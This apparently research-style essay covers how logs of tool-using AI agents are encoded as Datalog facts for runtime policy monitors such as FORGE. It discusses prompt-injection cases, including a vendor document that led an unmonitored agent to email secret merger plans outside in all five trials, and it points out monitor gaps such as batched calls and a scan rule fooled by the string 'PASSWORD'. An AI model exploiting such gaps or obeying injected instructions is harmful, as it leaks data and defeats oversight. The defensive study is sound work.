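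The edge marks only possible influence. Chinaei links the next call because nobody can observe whether the refusal affected the model's reasoning, and he concedes that this will flag harmless calls and miss influence that appears later.

ARM's use of the edge is harder to defend, because it refuses any call that a counterfactual edge reaches. Read literally, the pseudocode would refuse whatever call came next, record that as a new denial, and then refuse the call after that. Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attack scenarios, which can't show how often this would happen in normal work. In the drug-safety experiment, FORGE blocked 40 database queries, and the agents recovered by calling the registration tool and trying again. ARM's rule would have blocked the registration call too.

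None of this is a reason to leave denials out of the record. A policy could keep the `denied` rows and restrict only later calls that send data out of the firm. The encoder could also record the refusal notice as something the agent read, and then treat its influence like that of any other text.

### Resent, shortened and edited history

Each request to the model normally includes the conversation so far. Excluding the system prompt, the five requests in the invoice run contain 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10 messages and outputs, a total of 29, of which only ten are distinct.

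If an encoder gives every copy in these requests a new identifier, it will record payment c4 twice, once from the agent's fourth turn and again from the history sent for the fifth. A rule against double payments will then fire on a single payment. Removing duplicates by their text would wrongly merge two separate answers of "yes, go ahead". FORGE maps each message in a resent history to the event it already has. ATIF flags copied steps, and Arize's converter uses the flagged steps as context without creating their events again.

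One fact per message is enough for most rules, but it leaves out what the model had in front of it at a given moment. Long runs outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the program then cuts old messages or replaces them with a summary. To record the effect, an encoder needs one fact per message per request:

```
shown(R, X)      % request R contained message or output X
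produced(R, M)   % request R led to the agent's message M
```

Suppose the contact list o2 had included a warning about forged Northwind invoices. In one run, the agent has o2 in its context when it pays. In another, the program has meanwhile replaced the older outputs with a summary that omits the warning. The `output` relation has a row for o2 in both runs, so it can't answer the question "had the agent still seen the warning?" The `shown` relation can:

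```
paid_despite(C, W) :-
    call(C, send_money), in_message(C, M),
    produced(R, M), shown(R, W), warning(W).
```

If the policy forbids any payment after a warning, the simpler facts are enough to show that both runs violate it. But the runs need different repairs, because the model ignored the warning in the first and the program removed it in the second. An extra row for the summary helps only if the encoder also records which items the summary replaced. Checking whether the summary kept the warning then requires reading its text.

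Programs also edit the history for a single request. In another of their case studies, Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a personal assistant from revealing why its owner was unavailable. When the monitor rejected an answer, the model had to rewrite it using only that answer and the reason for the rejection, without the private messages it had retrieved earlier. With one fact per message, those private messages would appear to be still available for the rewrite, but `shown` records that they were not.

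The extra detail takes a lot of storage. If each turn adds k items, n requests contain roughly kn²/2 item appearances. Arize's converter stores the reconstructed history with every model call, and according to its documentation, sessions of about 16 turns or more with many tool calls can exceed size limits, causing data loss in the viewer. Storing identifiers instead of text makes each row smaller but doesn't reduce the number of rows. A more compact encoding would record only when each item entered and left the context, and derive the rest with a rule.

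The `shown` rows are also only as reliable as their source. Arize's converter doesn't have the request that the program sent, so it rebuilds each model input from the log and labels it as reconstructed. If the program shortened a long contact list without logging the change, the rows would wrongly show that the model received the whole list.

Missing files can do the same damage on a larger scale. When an agent's context window fills up, Harbor continues the session in a new file, and Arize's converter joins the parts only if it receives them together. An encoder that read only the second file of a long invoice run might miss the employee's answer and so flag a payment she had approved. Shortened logs carry a similar risk. Letta (2026) proposes a compact format for agents that learn from past sessions, keeping only the details needed to understand what happened. That may be enough for an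 agent forming memories, but a policy checker can't recover a tool output that was cut from the log.

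## Positions, turns and time

An employee's approval of a payment counts only if it comes before the payment. The facts for the two events don't show which came first, because the rows of a relation have no order. If a rule depends on order, the encoder has to store that order in dedicated columns.

### Four encodings of order

An encoder can number every event by its position in the log, or link each event to the next one. It can also give each event a turn and a place within the turn, where a turn starts with a message from the agent and runs until the agent's next message. Or it can record the clock time. For the employee's answer (m5), the agent's next message (m6) and the payment in that message (c4), the four encodings produce these rows, with times in seconds since the run began:

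```
pos(m5, 11).      pos(m6, 12).      pos(c4, 13).
next(m5, m6).     next(m6, c4).
slot(m5, 3, 2).   slot(m6, 4, 1).   slot(c4, 4, 2).
at(m5, 95).       at(m6, 98).       at(c4, 98).
```

Each encoding has its own definition of `before`:

```
% index
before(A, B) :- pos(A, I), pos(B, J), I < J.

% next event
before(A, B) :- next(A, B).
before(A, B) :- next(A, X), before(X, B).

The fact `slot(A, T, I)` records that item A is at place I in turn T. A comes before B if A is in an earlier turn, or if both are in the same turn and A has the lower place number:

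```prolog
% turn and place
before(A, B) :- slot(A, T, _), slot(B, U, _), T < U.
before(A, B) :- slot(A, T, I), slot(B, T, J), I < J.
```

% timestamp
before(A, B) :- at(A, S), at(B, T), S < T.
```

The payment rules can then stay the same under all four. Let `approves(M, C)` mean that the user agreed in message M to the payee and amount of call C. This rule requires approval before payment:

```
cleared(C) :- approves(M, C), before(M, C).
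violation(C) :- call(C, send_money), not cleared(C).
```

The rule accepts an approval no matter how old it is. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE is even looser, because it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the user's earlier messages without tying it to a particular reservation. Confirming one booking therefore also counts as confirming the next.

Harrow might want something stricter, with no other call between the approval and the payment, because another call could bring in an email that changes what the agent does:

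```
interrupted(M, C) :-
    approves(M, C), before(M, X), call(X, _), before(X, C).
fresh(C) :-
    approves(M, C), before(M, C), not interrupted(M, C).
violation(C) :- call(C, send_money), not fresh(C).
```

The invoice run passes both rules, since only m6 lies between m5 and c4. But rules this strict can also block legitimate work. When Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog, some versions blocked cancellations that the hand-written policy allowed. One of the two conditions responsible required the customer's most recent message to confirm the cancellation.

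| Encoding | Approval before payment | No other call in between |
|---|---|---|
| index | machinery: a comparison | machinery: comparisons |
| next event | machinery: recursion | machinery: recursion |
| turn and place | machinery: a comparison | machinery: comparisons |
| timestamp | machinery: a comparison | machinery: comparisons, and ties stay unordered |
| one `before` row per pair | direct | direct |

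Comparing numbers requires an extension to plain Datalog, which treats 11 and 13 as names with no numeric order. It is the simplest such extension, and FORGE's policies already use it for clearance levels. The last encoding, which VIGIL uses, stores each pair of events once, with the earlier event first, so both rules can be written directly. That takes n(n−1)/2 rows for n events, or 136 for the 17 events of the invoice run and 499,500 for a run of a thousand events.

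A rule that uses `next` can avoid recursion if it looks a fixed number of steps ahead. The condition `next(M, A), next(A, C)` matches the answer, the agent's message and the payment only when they are consecutive. If the program inserts a system message between them, the condition fails and the rule flags a valid payment.

If an encoder leaves out an event, the index still orders the rest, but a `next` chain breaks unless the encoder links the events on either side of the gap. If the chain breaks, no approval before the break counts for payments after it.

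*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* deliberately leaves out some events when it encodes STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attack chains. It keeps only the events that its policies classify as risky actions or approvals, which leaves 357 time points. According to the study, this is sound for a rule that only checks whether an approval ever came earlier, because the number of other events in between doesn't matter. But if the encoder drops read-only calls, it can miss violations of the stricter payment rule, because a run that reads a new email between approval and payment has the same facts as one that doesn't.

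Some rule languages have ordering built in. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that writes a regular expression over tool calls for each task. The expression `read_inbox . send_email` permits an email only after the inbox has been read. It also forbids any other call in between, because Sapien denies calls that the expression doesn't mention. Allowing other calls there takes extra symbols, unlike in Datalog, where they are allowed unless extra lines forbid them. Sapien's shuffle operator lets the steps of independent subtasks interleave while keeping the order within each subtask, so a policy doesn't have to list every possible interleaving.

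### Several calls in one turn

Suppose the agent issues two calls in turn 4, read_inbox and send_money. If read_inbox comes first in the list, the index puts it between the approval and the payment, and the stricter rule fires. If send_money comes first, the payment passes. Yet the agent wrote both calls before either ran, so no new email influenced the payment in either case. The index treats list order as the order of events, as do next-event links and places within a turn.

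List order may not be execution order either. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examines LangGraph, an agent framework whose standard component for running tools starts all of a turn's calls at once. If two calls edit the same file, the result can depend on which finishes last. According to the paper, a reader can't tell from the transcript that effects happened in a different order from the calls. Whether this happens also depends on the model, because some models put order-dependent calls in one turn and others spread them over several.

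The order of the outputs doesn't necessarily show which call finished first. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes an agent program that sends independent reads as a batch and returns the results in the order of the requests, whichever read finished first. *SimpleTool* (2026), which trains models to produce one call at a time, converts parallel calls in its training data into a sequence and randomly shuffles the earlier ones so that the model learns no order among them. An index built from such data would order the same batch differently in different copies.

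An encoder can avoid inventing an order by keeping the turn number and dropping the place. The two calls in turn 4 are then unordered, and the payment passes the stricter rule in both cases. The turn number is also enough to check that approval came before payment, because a user's answer always falls between two agent messages. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses a similar rule, which allows a destructive call only in a turn that follows the user's confirmation.

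The same paper shows where a turn number alone is not enough to order calls. In its "tool programs", a call can use the result of an earlier call in the same turn. `$1`, for example, refers to the first call's result. If the agent looks up a supplier's account in call 1 and pays into `$1.account` in call 2, the lookup has to finish first. But both calls have the same turn number, so a rule that requires a lookup before each payment would flag this run if it compared only turn numbers.

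List positions would fix that, but they would also order calls that don't refer to each other. The paper's latency estimate groups calls into levels and counts only the slowest call in each, which treats calls at the same level as simultaneous. An encoder could store the level instead of the list position, provided that the program finishes one level before it starts the next.

When an agent runs branches in parallel, each fact needs another column to record its branch. In an example from *SafePar* (2026), which monitors microservices (small programs that call one another), an agent runs several execution branches in parallel, and each branch must check an action's safety before running it. Suppose the log shows a safety check in branch 1 followed by an action in branch 2. If the facts record only position, a rule that requires an earlier check will pass the action, even though branch 2 never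 made one.

### What batching did to a benchmark's rules

Agents often make several tool calls in one turn, even where a policy forbids it. Both customer-service domains that Palumbo and colleagues took from τ²-Bench allow the agent only one tool call at a time, though the benchmark doesn't explicitly score this rule. In runs without FORGE, 34.5% of airline turns with tool calls and 20.6% of retail turns with tool calls had more than one. The shares were almost the same with FORGE, at 34.0% and 20.4%, but the FORGE policies in the evaluation didn't enforce the rule.

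The rule would have been easy to write, given a turn column:

```
violation(C) :-
    call(C, _), call(D, _), C != D,
    slot(C, T, _), slot(D, T, _).
```

This rule is direct because it joins four rows and checks that two names differ. The violation can't be detected if only calls are indexed, because five calls in one turn get the same numbers as five calls in five turns. Indexing messages as well lets the rule check whether an agent message lies between two calls.

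Batching also affects how many violations of other rules an audit finds. An item change locks a retail order, so an agent that also has to change the address must update the address first. In 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues found 11 address updates that came after an item change, eight in the same batch and three in a later turn. A rule that compares only turn numbers finds just the three in a later turn. A rule that uses list positions finds all 11, but the eight in the same batch count only on the assumption that list order is meaningful. The one-call rule catches those eight without that assumption.

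Most of these runs still earned full marks, including all three with the update in a later turn and six of the eight with a batch. In the three later-turn cases, the final database matched the expected one even though the changes were made in reverse. A checker that checks only the order's final state therefore can't enforce a rule about the sequence of changes.

Banning batches gives up the benefits of parallel calls, which collect more information per turn and reduce the number of steps. For this reason, *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, deliberately prompts the model to make a set number of calls in each step. A policy could keep most of these benefits by restricting only calls that change something, which are the only calls covered by the second of Harrow's eight test violations.

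### When elapsed time matters

Positions and turns can't show how long anything took. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* demonstrates this with a policy that allows an export only if the user consented to it within the last 24 hours. The test uses MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic with time limits. Its log contains five events, all about the same object:

| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | Verdict |
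|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | | |
| 12 | export | 12 hours | passes |
| 48 | export | 48 hours | violation |
| 50 | consent | | |
| 60 | export | 10 hours | passes |

The study uses a log written for the test because the public collections it replayed contain no timestamps. The log shows what the language can express, but it doesn't measure how often agents act on stale consent.

In MonPoly's language the violation takes one line:

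```
export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))
```

The operator `ONCE[0,24]` means "at some point in the last 24 hours". (The prose version of the policy requires consent less than 24 hours old, whereas the formula also accepts consent that is exactly 24 hours old.) Datalog has no such operator, so a rule has to do the subtraction itself, here with times in hours:

```
consented(E) :-
    export(E, O), consent(M, O), at(E, T), at(M, S),
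    S <= T, T - S <= 24.
violation(E) :- export(E, O), not consented(E).
```

Detecting the violation takes extra machinery even with timestamps, and is impossible without them. Suppose two runs both record consent at hour 0, but the export happens at hour 12 in one and at hour 48 in the other. The first run complies and the second doesn't, yet both have the same event positions (1 and 2), next-event links and turn numbers.

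The study's second policy limits how often a device can be operated, forbidding a third operation within six hours. In the study's log, operations at hours 0, 2 and 5 trigger a violation at hour 5. Operations at hours 30, 33 and 40 don't, because no six-hour window contains all three. Checking the policy requires counting operations as well as subtracting times. Each operation also needs its own identifier, which the log supplies.

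Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding temporal operators to FORGE's language so that rule writers wouldn't have to handle timestamps by hand. That would shorten the rules, but something would still have to trigger deadline checks. If Harrow requires a receipt within an hour of each payment, the violation is a missing receipt, and a monitor that runs only when the agent proposes a call may never detect it. The program has to schedule a check or add clock events to the trace.

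### Proposal, execution and logging

A single time for c4 is ambiguous, because the model proposes the payment, the program runs it some time later, and the log may record it later still. Suppose Harrow's approvals expire after 24 hours, and the agent proposes a payment ten minutes before its approval expires. If the payment then waits half an hour for a busy tool, it is proposed while the approval is valid but runs after the approval has expired. The policy has to specify which time counts, and the schema needs a column for that time.

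*Agentao* (2026), a program for running tool-using agents, provides several of these moments. It emits a permission event before a call starts and a final event when the call completes, fails or is cancelled. If the log also has start times, a rule can test whether one call finished before another began:

```
done_before(A, B) :- ends(A, F), begins(B, S), F <= S.
```

Two calls overlapped if neither finished before the other started. List positions couldn't show whether calls overlapped. This matters in Agentao because independent tools may run in parallel there, while calls to the same tool instance run one at a time.

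Batching also means that a call can be checked before an earlier one has run. In Agentao, calls that have passed the permission check can run together as a batch. Suppose the agent proposes two payments of the same invoice in one turn. If the monitor checks both before either runs, a rule that forbids a payment only when an earlier one has been executed will allow both. Sapien checks proposed calls and records completed ones in separate steps, and the check doesn't change the engine's state. A program that made both checks before either payment could therefore pay twice under a Sapien policy that allows only one payment.

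A rule can close this gap by also comparing proposals within a turn:

```
violation(C) :-
    proposed(C), proposed(D), same_invoice(C, D),
    slot(C, T, J), slot(D, T, I), I < J.
```

The rule blocks only the later payment in the list. An invented order does no harm here because it only determines which of two equivalent payments is blocked.

Logging can lag behind events too. FORGE numbers the updates to its record of events, and each check includes the number of the update that the policy engine must reach before giving a verdict. These numbers track what the engine has received, which may differ from the order in which events happened. Palumbo and colleagues concede that if a monitored method starts concurrent tasks whose messages FORGE doesn't intercept separately, a check made while the method is running may miss some of those messages.

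When timestamps come from different machines, their clocks may differ. Suppose the chat server's clock is two seconds fast and the payment server's is two seconds slow. The employee's answer at second 95 gets the timestamp 97, and the payment at second 98 gets the timestamp 96. The payment appears to come first, so the approval rule raises a false alarm. With the errors reversed, the rule could pass a payment that really came before the answer. If every clock is within two seconds of the true time, two timestamps prove the order only when they differ by more than four seconds.

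A timestamp error of a few seconds affects a 24-hour limit only near the boundary. Turn numbers are usually safer for checking that approval came before payment, as long as one program assigns them. An encoder can store both and use turns for order and timestamps for durations. In Palumbo and colleagues' model, an event comes after everything its producer had already received or done, so some pairs of events have no order between them.

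## Links that record influence

The agent received Northwind's email before it wrote to finance, but that order alone doesn't show whether the email affected what the agent wrote. A rule also needs facts about whether the email was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or whether something in the message was derived from the email. Several relations in a log are relevant to this, and people tend to call the earlier event the "parent" in each of them.

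### Four kinds of parent

| Relation | Example from the invoice run | How an encoder gets it |
|---|---|---|
| containment | message m7 contains call c5 | from the nesting in the log |
| reply | output o1 answers call c1 | from the call's identifier |
| shown-to | the request that produced m7 included o1 | from the program's requests to the model |
| derived-from | the account in c4 also appears in o2 | by comparing or tracking values |

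With r5 for the fifth request to the model, the facts are:

```
in_message(c5, m7).
output_of(o1, c1).
shown(r5, o1).    produced(r5, m7).
derived(c4, o2).
```

Containment and reply only link items within a single turn. From c5 they lead back only to m7, and from o1 only to c1 and m2. No path connects Northwind's email to the email sent to finance, so a rule that follows only these two relations can't detect untrusted influence on an email. The shown-to rows connect one turn to the next.

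If an encoder puts all four relations into one table called `parent`, a rule that looks up which message issued c4 returns both m6 and the contact list o2. In FORGE, an action's "parent identifier" identifies the message that initiated it. That message usually contains the action, but a tool's code may also send its own web request, which no message in the log contains. FORGE keeps the initiating message's identifier in a variable while the code runs and attaches it to any such request.

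Containment and reply links are normally in the log already, but the other two often have to be reconstructed. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds dependencies from finished logs, because those logs rarely contain them. The paper points out that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, while a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier.

### FORGE's event graph

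Palumbo and colleagues define an order called happens-before, in which one event precedes another if it occurred earlier and may have influenced it. The order has three sources:

- **Local order.** If an entity (an agent, a user, a tool) produces one event and then another, the earlier event precedes the later one.
- **Message order.** If an entity receives a message before it produces an event, the message precedes that event.
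- **Tool order.** A call precedes its result, and the result precedes any later event that uses or observes it.

The order is also transitive, so if A precedes B and B precedes C, A precedes C. Two events are concurrent if no such path connects them, regardless of their positions in the log. Palumbo and colleagues compare this order to the happens-before relation that Leslie Lamport defined in 1978 for distributed systems.

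The running monitor builds its graph from what each operation consumed. When a model produces a response, FORGE links the response to every message in the history that the program supplied. It treats the model as a black box and makes no attempt to guess which of those messages mattered. In the report's schema, the links are:

```
link(M, X) :- produced(R, M), shown(R, X).
link(C, M) :- in_message(C, M).
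link(O, C) :- output_of(O, C).
link(U, M) :- last_seen(U, M).
```

The later event comes first in each row, as in FORGE's own `DependsOn`. (FORGE's diagrams draw the arrow the other way, from the earlier event to the later one, so it's easy to encode the relation backwards.)

The last line covers messages from the user, which no event inside the system produced. By convention, FORGE links a user's message to the most recent message in that user's view of the conversation. The employee's "yes, go ahead" (m5) therefore depends on the agent's question (m4). Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a true causal claim. The link is useful for approvals because it identifies the question the user was probably answering. However, if the agent posts something else after its question, the link will point to the wrong message.

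Two recursive rules then spread a label along the links, and two more do the same for secrets:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- link(E, X), tainted(X).

has_secret(E) :- sensitive(E).
has_secret(E) :- link(E, X), has_secret(X).

violation(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

Suppose the encoder writes `untrusted(o1)` for Northwind's email. The request that produced m3 included o1, so m3 is tainted, and so are the call it contains, the subagent's summary and the agent's question. By the end, 12 of the run's 17 events are tainted, all except m1, m2, c1, c2 and o2.

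One of the 12 is the employee's own answer, which gets the label through the user-message convention. A policy that accepted only untainted approvals would reject hers, along with any approval given in reply to an agent that had read outside email. Removing the convention would remove the label from her answer but not from the payment, because the model also had the original email in its history when it wrote m6. An encoder can keep `last_seen` out of `link` so that each policy can follow or ignore it.

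If the contact list also counts as sensitive, because it contains bank accounts, every event from m3 on carries both labels. The email to finance still passes, since both recipients work at Harrow. But if the employee had asked for a copy to go to Northwind, the rule would have blocked it, even though the receipt contains nothing that Northwind doesn't already know.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this form on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini. A vendor's document contained instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. Without FORGE, the agent sent them in all five trials, despite a prompt instruction not to leak data. With the rule in place, the agent tried six times to email an outside address, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The experiment's harmless task was to send an internal report to an internal recipient, which this rule could never have blocked, so the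 experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

The labels also never wear off. In the case of the personal assistant that had to rewrite an answer without its owner's private messages, the rewrite still depends on the rejected answer, and the rejected answer depends on those messages. `has_secret` would mark "Friday afternoon is open" as secret. FORGE's policy for that assistant avoids the problem by having a language model judge the text of each answer. A policy that uses labels can stop them at an event that has passed a review:

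```
has_secret(E) :-
    link(E, X), has_secret(X), not reviewed(E).
```

This version replaces the recursive rule above. The stratification requirement means that `reviewed` can't itself depend on `has_secret`.

### When influence is nearly the same as order

The five requests in the invoice run give 29 shown-to links, each from a message or output to a later agent message. These links cover every pair in the run in which a message or output comes before an agent message, because each request contained everything that had happened so far.

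Across all 17 events, 136 pairs have one event earlier than the other. Following every kind of link, including the user-message convention, connects 132 of them. The four exceptions all come from the first turn, where the agent issued two calls at once:

| Earlier in the log | Later in the log | Why no link connects them |
|---|---|---|
| c1, read the inbox | c2, list the contacts | the same message contains both |
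| c1 | o2, the contact list | o2 answers c2 |
| c2 | o1, Northwind's email | o1 answers c1 |
| o1 | o2 | different tools returned them |

FORGE's formal definition connects even more pairs, because local order puts c1 before c2 and therefore before o2. That leaves two of the 136 pairs unconnected.

For a single agent that sees its full history, "may have influenced" is barely different from "came earlier". A rule against untrusted influence on c5 gives the same result whether it uses `before(o1, c5)` or the recursive taint rules, and `before` needs only an index comparison. The shown-to rows add little until the program drops old messages or a second agent appears.

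Suppose Harrow also runs an agent that emails a newsletter to outside subscribers, and one log records both agents. The invoice agent reads Northwind's email and the contact list, and a moment later the newsletter agent sends its email. A rule that checks only the order of events in the log fires, because untrusted text and bank accounts both came before an external email. But the newsletter agent never received anything from the invoice agent, so no link leads from the contact list to the newsletter, and a rule that follows links in the event graph correctly allows the newsletter.

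Information can influence a subagent even if it isn't in the subagent's own context. The subagent that checks the scan has its own history, which doesn't include the contact list. But the main agent had the contact list in its context when it wrote the subagent's instructions, so there is still a path from o2 through m3 and c3 to the subagent. Omitting this path from the encoding means assuming that nothing from the contact list got into the instructions.

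A rule based only on the order of events can also allow too much. Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety experiment required each new session of the agent that queries the database to obtain its own approval. If a rule only required an earlier approval in the log, the first approval would cover later queries from every session. FORGE's policy instead requires the approval to be among the events that the query depends on, within the same agent session.

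### Invariant's arrow

Invariant's rule language has its own way to connect events. These conditions, adapted from Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, match an email sent after the agent read its inbox:

```
(inbox: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
inbox is tool:get_inbox
call is tool:send_email
```

Invariant Labs' documents explain the arrow in different ways. *Invariant Security Analyzer*, the introduction to an older version, describes it as a data-flow relation, where data from one call "can flow into" another. According to *Dataflow Rules*, the arrow means that one event follows another, with any number of steps in between. A second operator, `~>`, matches only direct successors.

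The examples are consistent with reading `->` as order. In one, a user pastes a GitHub token into the chat, and the agent later opens a pull request whose text mentions an API key but doesn't include the token. The rule requires a message containing a secret, followed by a call to one of two outward-facing tools, and doesn't compare the message with the call's arguments. The input is a plain sequence of events, and the documented event classes record containment and replies but have no field for what a model request included. As documented, then, `->` is the `before` relation of an index encoding.

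Using `~>` for replies would be a mistake when calls run in parallel, because the documentation requires that no other message come between the two events. In the invoice run, Northwind's email arrives between the call for the contact list and its output, so on a literal reading `~>` would not connect the two, but the call identifier would.

In a table comparing runtime monitors, Palumbo and colleagues mark Invariant as lacking recursive queries, causal dependencies and support for multiple agents. This is a limitation for concurrent agents, because the arrow would connect the contact list with the unrelated newsletter. For one agent with its full history, the difference is much smaller than the table suggests. Arrows could express FORGE's rule against sending secrets after reading untrusted text, with one rule for each order in which the agent might read the two documents. This wouldn't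 need recursion, because "earlier than" is already transitive.

### The scan before the push

Another of FORGE's policies controls when a coding agent may push code to a shared repository. Every edit must first go through a security scan, and a scan counts for an edit only if the edit is among the events that the scan depends on. A simplified version looks like this, where edits and scans are the outputs of the tools that made them:

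```
depends(A, B) :- link(A, B).
depends(A, B) :- link(A, X), depends(X, B).

covered(E) :- edit(E), passed_scan(S), depends(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- edit(E), not covered(E).
violation(P) :- push(P), uncovered(_).
```

(FORGE's version also requires the push to depend on the scan.)

Palumbo and colleagues describe a run in which a user asks for a search function in a small web service. The agent writes a database query that inserts the user's text directly, which lets an attacker run commands on the database. The unit tests pass because they don't cover this flaw, and the agent tries to push the code. FORGE blocks the push because no scan covers the edit. The agent runs the scan, which fails because of the flaw, then rewrites the query and runs a second scan, which passes. When the model requested the second scan, its history contained both edits, so the scan depends on both and covers both.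 After a separate scan for leaked passwords and keys, the push goes through.

An agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards, because a scan doesn't depend on later edits. An index of list positions could also enforce this. The index and the links give different results when the agent requests an edit and then a scan in the same turn. If the program runs both at once, the scanner may have read the old file, but the index would still treat the edit as covered because it comes first in the list. Under the link rules, neither output depends on the other, so the edit stays uncovered and FORGE's graph would require another scan.

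A dependency link shows only that the agent had seen the edit when it asked for a scan, not that the scanner read the edited file. If the scan tool accepts a folder as an argument, the agent could scan the wrong folder and the rule would still count the scan. The published rule also accepts any scan output that contains the string "PASS", so it would count a failing report that quotes a line containing "PASSWORD".

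A companion rule adds up the size of all uncovered edits and blocks further editing above 1,000 changed lines, so that agents don't leave scanning to the end. If the scan of those lines fails, the edits remain uncovered, and the rule as printed also blocks the edit that would fix the fault.

### Extra links and missing links

Palumbo and colleagues call extra links conservative, because they can only make the monitor block more, and warn that missing links leave a policy blind to part of the context. That holds for the taint rules, where a link can only lead to a refusal. In the push rule a link leads to permission, and the effects are reversed:

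| | Rules that forbid because of a link | Rules that permit because of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Extra link | false alarm | missed violation |
| Missing link | missed violation | false alarm |

If an encoder linked each tool's output to everything earlier in the log, one agent's scan would count as covering an edit that another agent had made in a different copy of the code, and the push would go through without a scan of that edit.

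A policy can permit too much even when the links it relies on are correct. In FORGE's policy for the personal assistant, an outside client may receive project data if a vice-president's approval is among the events that the reply depends on. The published condition doesn't name a project, so once the agent has an approval in its history, any later reply to a client satisfies it, including one about a different project.

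Extra links can also come from linking every output of a step to every input when not every input affects every output. At one point in τ²-Bench, the program swaps the roles in a list of messages, turning each message into exactly one new message, so FORGE links each new message only to the one it came from. If it linked every new message to every old one, as it does for model responses, the first message in the conversation would depend on the last.

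Missing links often come from shared storage. Suppose the invoice agent saves the contact list to a shared file, and the newsletter agent later reads that file and mails its contents to subscribers. No message passed between the two agents. If each output links only to its own call, the secret label never reaches the newsletter agent. A rule can add the connection by matching the file's path P:

```
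link(O, W) :-
    output_of(O, C), reads(C, P), writes(W, P), before(W, C).
```

FORGE's formal definition would include this connection without the extra rule, because the file system is a single entity and local order applies to everything it returns. But the definition would also make opening a public price list depend on every file that any agent had opened before. Matching on the path avoids that, provided the encoder treats two spellings of a path as the same file.

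### Labels on the context or on each argument

The main drawback of treating everything in the history as an influence is false alarms. Palumbo and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo by running two policies in FORGE. One comes from FIDES, a system that attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to the agent's data. The FIDES policy forbids any consequential call once the context contains untrusted text, and forbids sending confidential content to a destination without clearance. Under this policy, the invoice agent could not pay Northwind or write to finance after opening the inbox.

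The other policy looks at where individual arguments came from. Its rule for tools that send something out is roughly this:

```
violation(A) :-
    sink(A), tainted(A), dest_value(A, V), not anchored(V).

anchored(V) :- user_request(Q), contains_identifier(Q, V).
anchored(V) :- known_destination(V).
```

A sink is a call that sends data somewhere. A value is anchored if it comes from the user's request, a record the operator maintains or another trusted source. A sink call can go ahead even in a tainted context if every destination is anchored. This rule requires more facts than the FIDES policy. The encoder has to supply rows for the trusted values and a `dest_value` row for each destination, which means identifying which argument of each tool holds a destination.

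For c5, the encoder writes two `dest_value` rows, one for each recipient. The employee wrote "finance" in her request and gave no address, so an exact search of the request finds neither address. The email passes only if Harrow's staff directory supplies both addresses as known destinations.

A call with no destination would pass this rule because there would be no value to check, so another rule denies a tainted call whose destination field is empty. For calls that delete, cancel or create something, the policy also checks whether the user requested that kind of effect. It checks only the user's original request, so text in an email can't count as consent. The specific target must meet a stricter test than `anchored`, which accepts only values from the user or from the operator's records.

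The experiment used the model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and five complete sweeps of the benchmark, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. These are the results when the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, a simple defense that comes with AgentDojo:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
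| none, repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| labels on the context (FIDES policy) | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| provenance of arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The gap between 0.6% and 0.9% comes from blocked attempts that AgentDojo counts as successes. Excluding those, 12 attacks succeeded under the FIDES policy and 10 under the provenance policy, all through the hotel recommendation, which neither policy checks. On these attacks, the finer policy was about as safe as the other and let the agent finish nearly twice as many ordinary tasks.

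Agents also recovered from refusals more often under the provenance policy. Among ordinary runs with at least one refusal, agents completed the task in 36 of 151 under the provenance policy and in 10 of 287 under the FIDES policy. This is expected, because an agent can correct a bad address but can't remove from its context an email it has already read.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of finer links, because the provenance policy also has rules about what the user asked for, which the FIDES policy lacks. The complete FIDES system also hides some tool results from the model, which keeps untrusted text out of the context. FORGE doesn't change the agent's loop, so the 33.2% result is for the FIDES policy alone and probably understates what the complete system could do. The attacks followed one fixed template and weren't designed to get around anchoring. The provenance policy still lowered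 completion of ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points compared with the repeated request alone, and results might be quite different with newer models.

The two policies also forbid different things. The published provenance rules check where an email goes but don't compare its body with its sources. If Northwind's email persuaded the agent to tell finance that the supplier's account had changed, the message would pass because its destination would be anchored. To stop untrusted content from influencing an email at all, a policy author still needs the links from the context and has to accept their false alarms.

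### What matching values can't find

The simplest way to get derived-from links is to look for the same value in two places. Wu and colleagues add a link when a call's arguments contain an identifier from an earlier output, such as a storage key, a filename or a web address. Sovara's *Edge Detection* documents a tool that maps data flow between model calls. The tool stores the text of every model response and links two calls if text from the earlier response reappears in the later call's input. This matching recovers shown-to links, which is useful when the program didn't record what it sent.

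A match doesn't identify the source when a value appears more than once. The account 55-0192 is in both the contact list and the subagent's summary of the scan, so the agent might have copied it from either. A rule that requires the account to appear in a trusted source allows the payment, while a rule that forbids any value found in an untrusted source blocks it. The first rule makes more sense for payments, since the money goes to the same account either way. Very short values produce coincidental matches under both rules, because a quantity of 2 will match something almost anywhere.

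Matching finds no link when the model changes a value it has read. If the agent reads a confidential plan to close a warehouse and writes to a supplier that "deliveries to the north will end in spring", the two texts may not share a phrase. If it pays the invoice in two halves of 920, that number appears in no earlier event.

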